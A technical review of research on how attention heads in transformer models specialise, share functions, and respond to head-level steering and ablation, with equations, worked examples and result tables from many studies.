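Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied a simplified attention layer whose training they could describe mathematically. Each input is a sequence of random vectors with $D$ dimensions. One of them, at a random position, also contains a signal, which is a mixture of a few hidden directions in proportions that vary from one input to the next. The layer has to find this vector and output it. Each head $h$ has a single learned vector $k_h$, gives each token $x_\ell$ a score of $k_h \cdot x_\ell$, and converts the scores into attention weights $a_\ell^h$ in the usual way. The layer's output is the average over its $H$ heads:

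$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell} a_\ell^h\, x_\ell$$

At first, all heads learn the same thing. If the signal has an average direction, they quickly align with it. Two heads with exactly equal vectors would receive the same updates and remain equal forever, so they can separate only because their random starting points differ. Along each hidden direction, the initial differences are of order $\eta/\sqrt{D}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the starting vectors. If the differences grow exponentially at some rate $c$, they become large after a training time of about

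$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{c}\log\frac{\sqrt{D}}{\eta}$$

This matches the scaling Sagitova and colleagues found in simulations. The heads separate first along the direction in which the signal varies most, then along weaker ones. A layer can therefore contain heads that have specialised for one distinction but still behave alike on another they haven't yet learned.

Heads can also remain redundant after training. If there are two hidden directions and each can contribute positively or negatively, the heads tend to settle on the four combinations of signs. In a layer with eight heads, about two should end up with each combination, so every head is specialised but most have a near-duplicate. Because each head learns a mixture of directions, its job may not match any single feature a researcher would think to name.

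Redundant heads do harm in this model because attention weights always sum to one, so a head that doesn't match the current signal still outputs a mixture of mostly irrelevant tokens. Sagitova and colleagues prove that if signals can occur in opposite directions, the ordinary layer can't reach zero error, even if it learns a fixed weight for each head. Versions that can switch a head off for particular inputs do better. Heads in language models may switch off in a similar way by attending mainly to the first token. In a different solvable model, of learning linear regression from examples, redundant heads do essentially no harm.

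The simplified layer has no output projections, residual stream or later layers, so it shows only that specialisation and redundancy can arise from the same training process. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) uses a different argument, which also predicts both specialised heads and heads that are safe to prune. In its analysis, dividing a fixed number of key dimensions among several heads reduces interference between the relations the layer has to recognise, but heads with too few dimensions can't represent those relations properly.

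### Were the heads selected to fit the story?

With hundreds of heads, a few will match almost any description by chance, and Voita and colleagues defined their three functions after inspecting the most important heads. Later studies handle this problem better. Basile and colleagues, in an experiment on reducing toxic language, selected heads using one list of offensive words and measured the effect on different offensive words. Reversing 32 selected heads lowered the frequency of those other words to 72% of its original level on one set of prompts and 56% on another. Reversing random heads from the same layers changed it to 121% and 102%. The ranking in *HydraHead* was also stable, as six samples gave nearly the same order as 32 (a rank correlation of 0.92).

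Testing a head on only one narrow task can make its function look narrower than it is. Basile and colleagues selected one set of heads for recognising handwritten digits and another for recognising house numbers, and many heads in the first set were also in the second. Reversing either set harmed the recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, compared tasks directly. They trained a model on tasks A and B together, then removed the 30% of heads most important for one task or the other. If $R_A(B)$ is the share of performance on task A that remains after removing B's heads, then

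$$D_A = R_A(B) - R_A(A)$$

is positive when A depends more on its own heads than on B's. In all ten pairs of tasks, and in all seven models they trained this way, the average of $D_A$ and $D_B$ was positive.

The separation was far from complete. In a BERT model trained on five tasks, removing the heads most important for judging whether one sentence follows from another cut accuracy on that task from 83.9% to 58.2%. Removing the heads most important for a question-answering task cut it almost as much, to 59.3%, while removing random heads cut it only to 80.7%. The two tasks evidently rely on many of the same heads. When Li and colleagues kept BERT's original weights and trained only the final classifiers, most of the differences between tasks were small, so much of the specialisation they measured came from the additional training.

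The results from the seven models also help answer the objection that researchers tend to study one model at a time, as in *HydraHead* and the work on the indirect-object circuit. Basile and colleagues found broadly similar results in several image-and-text models, though in Gemma3-12B, reversing 32 random heads reduced traffic-sign accuracy to 41% of its original level. Similar functions therefore recur across models, even though a particular head may have no close equivalent after retraining.

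## Can one function be spread over several heads?

On a view known as attention superposition, one head can serve several functions, and several heads can share a single function. Looking for the job of each head assumes instead that the single head is the right unit to study. If attention superposition occurs, removing one head would take away a small part of many functions. A layer could then look redundant when researchers test its heads one by one, even if none of its heads are copies of each other.

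### Why a function may need several heads

Each head can write in only a limited number of dimensions, at most 128 in Llama 3.1 8B. A function that has to carry more independent directions than that, such as copying any kind of content from one token to another, needs several heads. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) points out that a head can still recognise more concepts than it has dimensions if it represents each concept as a combination of a few dimensions. This also explains how one head can perform several functions.

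A head's attention weights are positive and sum to one, so it can average a property over several tokens but can't subtract one token's value from another's. Two heads can perform the subtraction together if they write along the same direction with opposite signs, because the layer adds their outputs.

There is some evidence that heads do write along overlapping directions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many dimensions a layer's combined attention output really uses. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the outputs (how much they extend in each direction), the effective rank is

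$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank equals the full number of dimensions if the outputs vary equally in all of them, and is lower if a few directions dominate. It was about 60% of the maximum for attention outputs and about 90% for feedforward outputs. The researchers attribute the lower figure for attention partly to overlap between the spaces that different heads write into. However, the effective rank would also be low if each head had a separate space and used it unevenly, so it doesn't measure how much any two heads overlap.

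### Two heads that detect the start of a number

Suppose a later layer needs to know where a number begins, and that each digit is one token. Head A attends to the current token and writes 1 along a direction $u$ if that token is a digit. Head B attends to the previous token and writes −1 along $u$ if that one is a digit. In the phrase "costs 4 7 dollars", they write:

| | costs | 4 | 7 | dollars |
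|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head B | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The later layer reads only $u$ and detects the start of a number when the total exceeds 0.5, which happens only at "4". Removing head B would make it also detect a start at "7", and removing head A would stop it from detecting any. Amplifying one head cannot make up for the loss of the other, because neither output alone contains enough information to tell a first digit from the rest.

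Real models contain features of roughly this shape. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 Anthropic research update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found many features that attend to the current token with a positive weight and to the previous token with a negative weight. They aren't sure what these features do, but suggest that the features may detect changes between tokens, much as edge detectors pick out changes within an image.

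Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, describe a more elaborate case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To place line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model tracks the character count, which it represents as a position along a curve in its internal space. According to Aktagon's summary of the paper, published under the same title (2026), no single head can produce enough curvature. Each of the heads involved in layer 0 contributes something close to a straight ray, the rays add up to a curve, and heads in layer 1 sharpen it.

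### Features that draw on several heads

To look for shared functions more widely, researchers train sparse autoencoders on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end. Each feature the autoencoder learns has a weight vector, which divides into one block $w^h$ per head. The feature's strength on a token is

$$f = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{h=1}^{H} w^h \cdot z^h\Big)$$

where $b$ is a constant. Each term of the sum is one head's contribution, so researchers can see whether a feature depends on one head or several. If $b$ is negative, several heads may have to contribute before the feature becomes active at all.

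*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature in a two-layer model that is active in questions beginning with "Which". Three heads in the same layer each explain more than 10% of the feature's variance, and all three mainly carry information from the word "Which". But if the word occurs twice, one head attends more to the later occurrence, while another attends to both about equally. It's therefore unclear whether the heads share one function or perform slightly different ones that the autoencoder has merged. Other features depend mostly on a single head. In the same layer, one head accounts for 94% of the variance of a feature that predicts a repeat of the word "board".

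He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, estimated how often heads share a function. They trained a substitute for each attention layer of Pythia-160M, replacing its 12 heads with about 6,000 small units that each write along a single direction. They then counted how many of the original heads were needed to account for 90% of each unit's output. About half the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. Elsewhere the paper says that only about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which matches the share that needed at least three. The 90% threshold is strict, so a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head still counts as shared.

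One of these units predicts "you" when the text repeats a phrase containing that word, and it draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5. Both are induction heads, but one contributes about six times as much as the other to induction overall. Two heads can therefore contribute about equally to one narrow function but very unequally to the broader behaviour that includes it.

Jermyn and colleagues tested the idea by comparing two substitutes for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. In one, each feature $f$ could combine the attention patterns of all the layer's heads with its own weights $c_h^f$, which could be negative:

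$$a_{ij}^f = \sum_h c_h^f\, a_{ij}^h$$

In the other version, each feature had to use a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the original layer equally well, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens.

Exact copies don't easily explain this result. If two heads had the same pattern, a feature could use either one and lose nothing. Near-copies with slightly different patterns might explain it, because averaging them could give a cleaner pattern than either has alone. Jermyn and colleagues present the work as preliminary and call this comparison only a moderate reason to believe in superposition. They also found that some features seem to span layers. An autoencoder trained jointly on the values of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error.

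### How many jobs does one head have?

In 2024, a team used autoencoders of this kind to examine all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. For each head, they listed the ten features with the largest weights on its output and judged whether they were related. All ten were related for only 14 heads, so the team estimated that more than 90% of heads do at least two tasks. They checked one head in layer 10 that seemed both to copy numbers and to complete web addresses. When they zeroed the heads in that layer one at a time, the effect of removing this one clearly stood out on both tasks.

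The estimate depends on what counts as one task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool from Anthropic for inspecting heads, describes one head that performs clearly separate tasks and another that may only appear to perform several. The first is in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had found that it measures line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also links the parts of long words that the tokeniser has split, and the parts of years, such as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs for these three behaviours form distinct clusters. This description is still incomplete, because the head attends strongly within years only from 1000 to 1986, a limit that nothing in the individual examples had suggested.

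Another head had seemed to choose answers to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text it also responds to dialogue and to examples of sentiment classification, with different features active in each case. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it does one general job, finding and copying content the model has marked as relevant, though they aren't fully convinced. The head's key matrix maps the features that mark relevant content close together, even though they are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, and the head then copies whatever it attends to. An annotator who looked at the features might well count three jobs instead of one. If many heads in GPT-2 Small are like this, the 90% estimate is too high.

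### Sets of heads that matter together

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, looked for groups of heads that are enough for a task. Like Voita and colleagues, they gave each head a gate, $G_{lh}$, but they left the model's own weights unchanged. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \log\frac{G_{lh}}{1-G_{lh}}$$

where $y$ is the correct text for prompt $x$. (They also capped the second term to keep it from dominating.) A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative one pushes them closed. They called a head facilitating if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, interfering if it stayed closed under pressure to open, and irrelevant if it simply followed the pressure.

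The results varied greatly between runs. For Llama-3.1-8B on grammar tasks, only 1.4% of heads were facilitating in all ten runs, but 68.5% were in at least one. Across the four models tested, about 25.6% of heads were facilitating on these tasks. If the same quarter of heads had been facilitating in every run, both Llama figures would be about 25%. If a random quarter had been facilitating each time, about 95% of heads would have appeared in at least one run and almost none in all ten. The results were closer to the random case, which implies that many different sets of heads are enough for these tasks. Mathematics was more consistent, with 25.3% of heads facilitating in every run.

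Plain redundancy also predicts this variation. If two heads are copies, pressure to close gates might leave one open in the first run and the other in the next. Interference is harder to explain by redundancy. On the grammar tasks, 59.2% of heads in the same model interfered in at least one run and 68.5% facilitated in at least one, so at least 27.7% helped in one run and interfered in another. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of these changes could be noise in the gates of heads that hardly matter, since no head interfered in all ten runs. The sets also span the whole model, so they don't show how heads within one layer interact.

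A study from July 2026 found a similar difference between single heads and groups. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that help a model answer from the meaning of a passage when the answer isn't a simple copy of the relevant words. For example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" but write towards the answer "Yuki". They measured how much head $h$ adds to the score of the correct answer $y$ by reading token $j$:

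$$\phi_{ij}^h = a_{ij}^h \left(v_j^h W_O^h\right) \cdot u_y$$

Here $u_y$ is the model's output vector for the answer. A head ranks highly if its contributions come mainly from the relevant passage rather than the surrounding text.

One experiment on Qwen3-8B disabled heads by replacing their queries with an average. Disabling the top five lowered a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0.321, and disabling the top 50 lowered it to zero. Disabling random heads never lowered it below 0.358. With the top heads disabled, simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts stayed close to normal, so these heads as a group seem fairly specific to retrieval, even if each has other functions.

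Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching, restoring one head's output at a time in a run where the relevant passage was missing or scrambled. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, though this is well above the roughly 0.1 expected by chance. They therefore regard their top-ranked heads as important collectively, but not necessarily individually.

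Part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The contribution score measures only what a head adds directly to the answer, while patching also includes the head's effects through later layers. Patching one head would also miss a function that needs several heads at once, because restoring only one of them wouldn't recover the function. The collapse after disabling 50 heads doesn't establish that they depend on one another, since removing 50 independent contributions could cause the same loss.

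### How to tell shared functions from copies

If several heads perform the same function and one is enough, removing heads should do no damage until the last one is gone, as in the earlier example with four heads. If each head supplies a different part of the function, damage should begin with the first removal, and removing the others may add little. Ablating the heads together can therefore do more damage than the sum of single ablations when the heads are copies, and less when they supply complementary parts.

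That comparison isn't always decisive because the model may need both copies, as in the earlier layer with two identical heads. The table shows error counts over the four tokens in the number example. In the first two rows, both heads signal the start of a number correctly, and the rows differ only in the later layer's threshold.

| Arrangement | Without B | Without A | Without both | Without B, with A doubled |
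|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies, both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Complementary parts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the surviving head can distinguish the last two rows, which ablation alone can't do. Chen and colleagues used this replacement test on an image model.

Information theory offers another way to separate copies from parts. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) explains how to divide what two sources $X$ and $Y$ reveal about a target $T$ into four parts:

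$$I(T; X, Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Uni}_X + \text{Uni}_Y + \text{Syn}$$

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. If two sources are exact copies, all their information is redundant. In the number example, if each token is equally likely to be a digit or not, independently of the others, the heads together provide 0.81 bits about whether a number starts. Of these, 0.31 are redundant and 0.50 are synergistic, so heads that read different tokens can still be partly redundant in this sense.

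*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applied a related method to pairs of heads in several models. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that removing synergistic heads disproportionately harms complex tasks, compared with removing redundant heads. The method uses only the size of each head's output, so two heads that write in perpendicular directions would look redundant if the sizes of their outputs rose and fell together. It also ranks each head by an average over all its partners, so it doesn't identify which heads in a layer work together.

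*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examines heads within one layer and concludes that groups of three heads in the first layers of three models are redundant. But in one model, nearly every pair of heads had the same score, 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500. A simple estimator would give this value for any two heads if it treated each of 500 samples as distinct, so the scores may reflect the estimator rather than the heads.

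A more direct test would start with heads in one layer that contribute to the same autoencoder feature, such as the three behind the "Which" feature. Researchers could remove them singly, in pairs and all together, holding later layers fixed to prevent self-repair, and then amplify the remaining heads. Because each head may have other functions, they should ideally remove only the part of its output that lies along $w^h$. If amplifying any one head restored the model's behaviour across many different texts, the heads would be copies for that function, whereas if only a particular combination restored it, the heads would be sharing the function.

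## Does it matter whether one steers single heads or the whole layer?

Steering a head with a fixed vector has the same effect as adding some vector to the residual stream after that layer's attention. The choice of heads matters because it determines which vectors are available. In most published comparisons, steering a few well-chosen heads worked better than steering a whole layer. However, some whole-layer methods did equally well, and few studies compared the chosen heads with random heads from the same layer.

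### One vector per layer

Suppose an editor adds a fixed vector $s^h$ to the output of each head $h$ before the output projection, with $s^h = 0$ for heads left alone. The residual stream after attention is then

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \left(z_i^h + s^h\right) W_O^h = x_i + \sum_h o_i^h + \underbrace{\sum_h s^h W_O^h}_{\delta}$$

The extra term $\delta$ is the same for every token and every text, so adding $\delta$ directly to the residual stream would give an identical model. Li and colleagues pointed out in *Inference-Time Intervention* that each layer received a single constant vector, however many heads they steered. An editor can store this vector in the output projection's bias, a constant that the layer always adds, which turns the steering into a weight edit. Li and colleagues released a version of Llama 2 7B edited this way.

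Steering only selected heads limits which vectors $\delta$ can be added to the residual stream. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, one head can write only to a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional stream, and three heads to at most 384 dimensions. One head's subspace contains on average 1/32 of the squared length of a random direction, so the best vector that head can add has a cosine similarity of only about 0.18 with that direction. With three heads, the similarity rises to about 0.31.

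Most studies calculate $s^h$ as a difference of means, the head's average output on texts that show a behaviour minus its average on texts that don't. Because the output projection is linear, these differences add up across heads to the difference for the layer's whole attention output. Steering every head in proportion to its own difference is therefore the same as steering the attention output, and steering only selected heads drops the other heads' terms from the sum. A difference of means taken from the residual stream is a different vector, because it also includes everything that earlier layers added.

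### Changes that depend on the text

The equivalence holds only if the added vector is constant. Multiplying a head's output by $\gamma$ adds $(\gamma - 1)\,o_i^h$, which varies from token to token. If a head writes one unit after a negation and nothing elsewhere, doubling its output adds a unit only after negations, whereas a fixed vector adds it everywhere. Setting the head's output to zero is the case $\gamma = 0$. The equivalence also doesn't cover copying a head's output from another run or changing where a head attends.

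Adding the same vector to every token's value adds that vector to the head's output, whatever the head attends to, because the attention weights sum to one. If only some tokens' values are changed, the effect depends on how much the head attends to those tokens. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* changes the values of only some tokens to handle conflicts between instructions, and its results depended heavily on which heads were steered. Steering a random half of all heads worked substantially worse than steering the heads its method selected, and made the output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering exactly the heads that the method had not selected worked even worse, and in some settings was worse than no steering.

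### Adding a signal and removing one

Redundancy makes it easier to add a signal than to remove it. In the earlier example, four heads in a layer each write one unit along a direction $u$, and the model needs at least two units to give an answer. When none of the four writes anything on a text, an editor can produce the answer by adding $2u$ through any one head whose output projection can write along $u$. When all four write, the editor has to silence three to change the answer and all four to remove the signal completely.

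Subtracting $4u$ through a single head would cancel the signal on texts where all four heads write, but it would leave $-4$ on every other text. For removal, it is better to work on the residual stream after the layer. If $u$ has length 1, the editor can delete the component along it:

$$x_i' \;\rightarrow\; x_i' - \left(x_i' \cdot u\right) u$$

This removes what all four heads wrote, and anything earlier layers wrote along $u$, so the editor doesn't need to know which heads were responsible. It fails if the heads encode the signal in different directions or if later layers write it again. Tan and colleagues warn that backup heads create a similar problem for head-level removal.

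Adding a signal can also require many heads if the editor copies their natural outputs, because each head supplies only its usual share of the signal. An editor who uses a steering vector instead can make it as large as necessary. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* describes a search for the heads that determine which panel of an image a model turns to next. Copying the outputs of 64 heads from another run changed the choice of panel in 61.9% of held-out cases, while copying the outputs of random heads never did.

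An informal experiment from August 2026 tested both directions. A researcher took a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned in further training to give bad medical advice, and ran it alongside the original on the same prompts. Copying the outputs of 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 from the original into the altered model repaired most of its answers to 36 held-out questions. An AI judge rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them:

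| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Altered | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Altered, 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Altered, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

In a multiple-choice test, copying the 17 heads moved the model's scores towards safe answers by 8.0, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. It also moved scores on unrelated science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random components, so some of the gain may not be specific to medicine. Accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100%. Copying all the heads in the same layers would show whether the choice of these 17 mattered.

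The researcher concluded that the method can cure a model but not corrupt one, which would be the opposite of the asymmetry above. But the two tests used different methods, with 17 heads for the cure and a single direction for the corruption. In a comparison that used the same direction for both, on 15 questions, removing it from the altered model raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6, and adding it to the original model lowered the number from 14 to 9. Adding a random direction of the same size to the original lowered the number to 12. These numbers are too small to show an asymmetry either way.

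### What a uniform layer would predict

If all heads in a layer were exact copies, each would supply the same steering vector, so it wouldn't matter which heads an editor steered, or how many, as long as the editor adjusted the strength to match.

Real steering vectors also contain off-target parts, because the two sets of texts differ in more than the behaviour of interest. Suppose a layer's 32 heads together supply 3 units along the useful direction, and each head's vector also has an off-target part of length 0.5 in an unrelated direction. Off-target parts in perpendicular directions combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

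| Where the useful part comes from | Heads steered | Useful part | Off-target part | Off-target per useful unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads, 1 unit each | All 32 | 3 | 2.83 | 0.94 |
| Three heads, 1 unit each | Those three | 3 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| All 32 heads equally | All 32 | 3 | 2.83 | 0.94 |
| All 32 heads equally | Any three | 0.28 | 0.87 | 3.08 |

If a layer's heads are specialised, selecting the right ones gives a cleaner vector. If the heads contribute equally, steering all of them works better because their off-target parts partly average out. So if steering a few selected heads works better than steering the whole layer, that is evidence that the heads differ, at least in what they write. Outperforming random heads is also evidence of this, but only if the random heads come from the same layers as the selected ones.

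### Selected heads and whole layers

In 2023, Li and colleagues steered the LLaMA-7B heads with the highest probe accuracy. At every generated token, they shifted each head's output in the direction from its average for false answers to its average for true ones. The main score on TruthfulQA combines how often answers are true with how often they are informative, so that a model can't score well by always declining to comment. Steering selected heads raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 35.4% for steering all heads and 31.2% for steering in random directions.

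They tuned the strength separately for each version, and the best setting for all heads was much weaker. That setting also disturbed the model's predictions less, so the two versions weren't compared at the same level of disturbance. The only alternatives tested were steering all heads and steering individually selected dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show whether random heads would have worked.

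Other abilities held up fairly well. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 35.7% to 40.2%, though the model's loss on web text also rose, from 2.16 to 2.41 nats per token. Stronger steering made the model answer "I have no comment" more often. When both methods could use only 5% of the questions, putting example answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering.

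In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) report a stronger advantage for steering a few heads. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards or away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. In each model they identified one attention layer where the persona seemed to arise, and the three heads in that layer that contributed most to its persona vector. They then measured how far steering could change the persona while an AI judge still rated the text at least 80 out of 100 for coherence.

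Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were all attempts to increase a harmful trait, where steering the residual stream worked best. When the goal was to make Qwen humorous, steering the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 28.9 for the layer's whole attention output and 29.6 for the residual stream just after it. By the equivalence, each of these methods adds one vector at the same point in the model, so the difference in scores comes entirely from which vector is added.

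They also steered heads one at a time, and the heads with the highest contribution scores tended to change the persona most. This partly follows from the score's definition, which measures how far a head's own steering vector extends along the layer's persona direction. Steering at equal strength therefore pushes a high-scoring head further in that direction.

Izawa and colleagues zeroed the high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 of Qwen in turn. The personas weakened sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Zeroing random heads had no such effect on the personas. Subtracting a steering vector through three heads could also suppress a persona, but this counteracts the signal without removing its sources. When steering increased harmful traits, residual-stream methods sometimes reduced MMLU scores and instruction-following less than the head method did. In two larger models,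 several layers also had high-scoring heads.

The three-head method was less successful on other behaviours. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, compared it with a method that selects heads throughout the model by how well words related to a property account for their outputs. Their method also limits each head's steering vector to directions linked to those words. The table shows results for Mistral-7B on reducing toxic answers and on making film reviews less positive. Perplexity, measured on Wikipedia, shows the cost to fluency:

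| Steering method | Toxic answers | Perplexity | Positive reviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 7.2 | 63.0% | 6.8 |
| Difference of means, every layer | 6.0% | 8.2 | 25.4% | 6.9 |
| Heads selected by probes | 10.2% | 8.1 | 44.4% | 6.8 |
| Persona-head method, one layer | 7.5% | 7.6 | 55.2% | 6.8 |
| Word directions, every layer | 1.0% | 10.1 | 0.8% | 7.9 |
| Word directions, selected heads | 2.0% | 8.2 | 0.9% | 11.6 |

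Across three models and three tasks, the full method beat the ordinary method of steering every layer in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, reducing sycophancy in Llama, no method worked. Selecting heads alone, without restricting the directions, produced most of the gain.

But the fifth row shows that restricting the directions can be enough even without selecting heads. For film reviews in Mistral, the every-layer version had the same effect as the full method and reduced fluency much less. It did worse in several other cases. In deepseek-7b, for example, it barely changed the sycophancy score, from 57.0 to 55.9, while the full method cut the score to 14.9 but nearly doubled perplexity.

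MMLU scores barely fell under the full method, partly because Tallini and colleagues rejected any steering strength that lowered a model's MMLU score by more than 1% on validation data. They allowed perplexity to double, so the full method could have a stronger effect even if its output became less fluent. They didn't include a baseline that steered randomly chosen heads, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right heads within a layer.

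### Steering one dimension of a head

If a head's vector mixes useful and off-target parts, the whole head may be too large a unit to steer. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on one head in layer 27 of Llama 2 7B, using yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.52% correctly. Two methods of steering the whole head raised this to 71.56% and 73.70%, while steering one of its 128 dimensions raised it to 74.53%. Steering some other dimensions lowered accuracy. The researchers tried one dimension in four, so 74.53% is the best of 32 attempts, and part of its small lead over whole-head steering may be luck.

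The researchers' full method steers at most 100 dimensions across the model. Averaged over five reasoning and mathematics tasks, the version for attention heads beat whole-layer steering in all three main models, by 1.2 points in Llama 2 7B, 1.7 in Gemma2-9B and 2.6 in Qwen3-8B. The researchers tested random selection on feedforward dimensions instead of heads. In Gemma, randomly chosen dimensions averaged 79.1%, compared with 84.0% for selected dimensions and 78.2% without steering. These comparisons cover the tasks the researchers steered for, not unrelated abilities. However, human raters gave the steered models' writing about the same quality scores as writing produced with other methods.

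The method multiplies each dimension by a factor, so its effect varies with the text. Replacing the multiplication with a fixed vector lowered the feedforward version's average in Gemma by 1.9 points. Changes that depend on the text therefore seem to have some advantage that no fixed vector can provide.

### Selected heads and random heads

In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive comparison with random heads. They steered three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters to refuse requests, be less sycophantic or write in verse. They ranked heads by activation patching. For example, they took a head's output from a request for verse, inserted it while the model processed the matching request for prose, and measured how much this raised the probability of a verse response.

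Steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads ranked in this way, 34% with heads selected by probes, and 27% with random heads, averaged over all models, tasks, steering methods and strengths. An output counted as a success only if it was fluent, relevant and showed the intended behaviour. Incoherent text therefore couldn't raise the success rate, but the rate doesn't measure whether steering made the model lose knowledge.

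Random heads can also work well at the right strength, though the averages don't show this. When the researchers steered 5% of the heads in Qwen towards refusal at strength 6, selected heads succeeded on 90% of prompts and random heads on 12%. Yet a random 10% of heads at strength 8 succeeded on 94%, as did all heads at strength 1. For sycophancy, a random 3% of heads reached 100%. Good selection made steering work with fewer heads or less strength, but it wasn't always necessary. These success rates are for the prompts that the researchers used to build the steering vectors. Steering worked less well on new datasets, where success on sycophancy fell to between 10% and 30%.

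*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) ranks heads by the vector that steering each one would add, rather than by probe accuracy. It ranks heads higher when their vectors favour the opening words that typically precede a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Steering the higher-ranked heads raised accuracy on school mathematics by an average of 16 percentage points across three models, apparently by making the models work through a problem instead of answering at once. Steering heads selected by probes sometimes did harm, cutting Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on harder problems from 40.8% to 23.6%. Steering random heads gave no reliable benefit, but these heads came from the whole model, so some of the advantage of selection may come from choosing better layers.

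Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found, in *REAL*, that probes were a poor way to choose heads. Their nonlinear selection method and linear probes chose almost entirely different sets of 48 heads in Qwen2.5-7B. On truthfulness, their method outperformed the 2023 method by an average of 20% in relative terms. It also steers higher-scoring heads more strongly, so the choice of heads may not explain the whole gain.

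### Several heads in several layers

Steering each head in its own layer can work better than combining the heads into one vector. A function vector represents a task, such as finding a word's opposite. Researchers build it from the average outputs of a few heads on prompts that call for the task, and they usually add these outputs and insert the sum at one layer. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) instead put each of 20 heads' average output back in that head's original place. This improved accuracy in all three models tested, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

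If all 20 heads were in one layer, adding their vectors there separately or as a sum would give the same result. The benefit must therefore come from using several layers, or from replacing the heads' normal output, if the separate version does that. Pham and colleagues also ranked heads in two ways that selected mostly different sets. When they chose a set for each task, both rankings gave similar accuracy, so more than one set of heads can trigger the same task. They did not compare either set with random heads or test unrelated abilities.

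### Do the results fit a uniform layer?

The persona experiment is the clearest evidence against uniformity, because three heads gave a better vector than the attention output of the same layer. The earlier experiments on reversing heads tied to colours or sentiments also count against it, because there the random heads did come from the same layers as the selected ones. Steering Qwen towards less sycophancy gave the result that best fits interchangeable heads, but heads with different functions could also explain it. They can still write along some of the same directions, and a strong enough vector from any of them might then change the answer.

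## Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is located?

A successful edit shows that changing certain heads can change a behaviour, but the unedited model may produce that behaviour through other heads. Even so, researchers often use edits to confirm a location, in four steps:

1. Use a heuristic, such as probe accuracy, to find heads that might carry the behaviour.
2. Change the outputs of those heads while the model runs.
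3. Check whether the behaviour changes as expected.
4. If it does, conclude that those heads carry it.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that such experiments don't show whether edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger, whether the behaviour could change without that edit, or whether editing another place would work better. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (February 2025), Wang and Veitch describe a case where the four steps lead to the wrong conclusion.

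### Simple steering favours the selected heads

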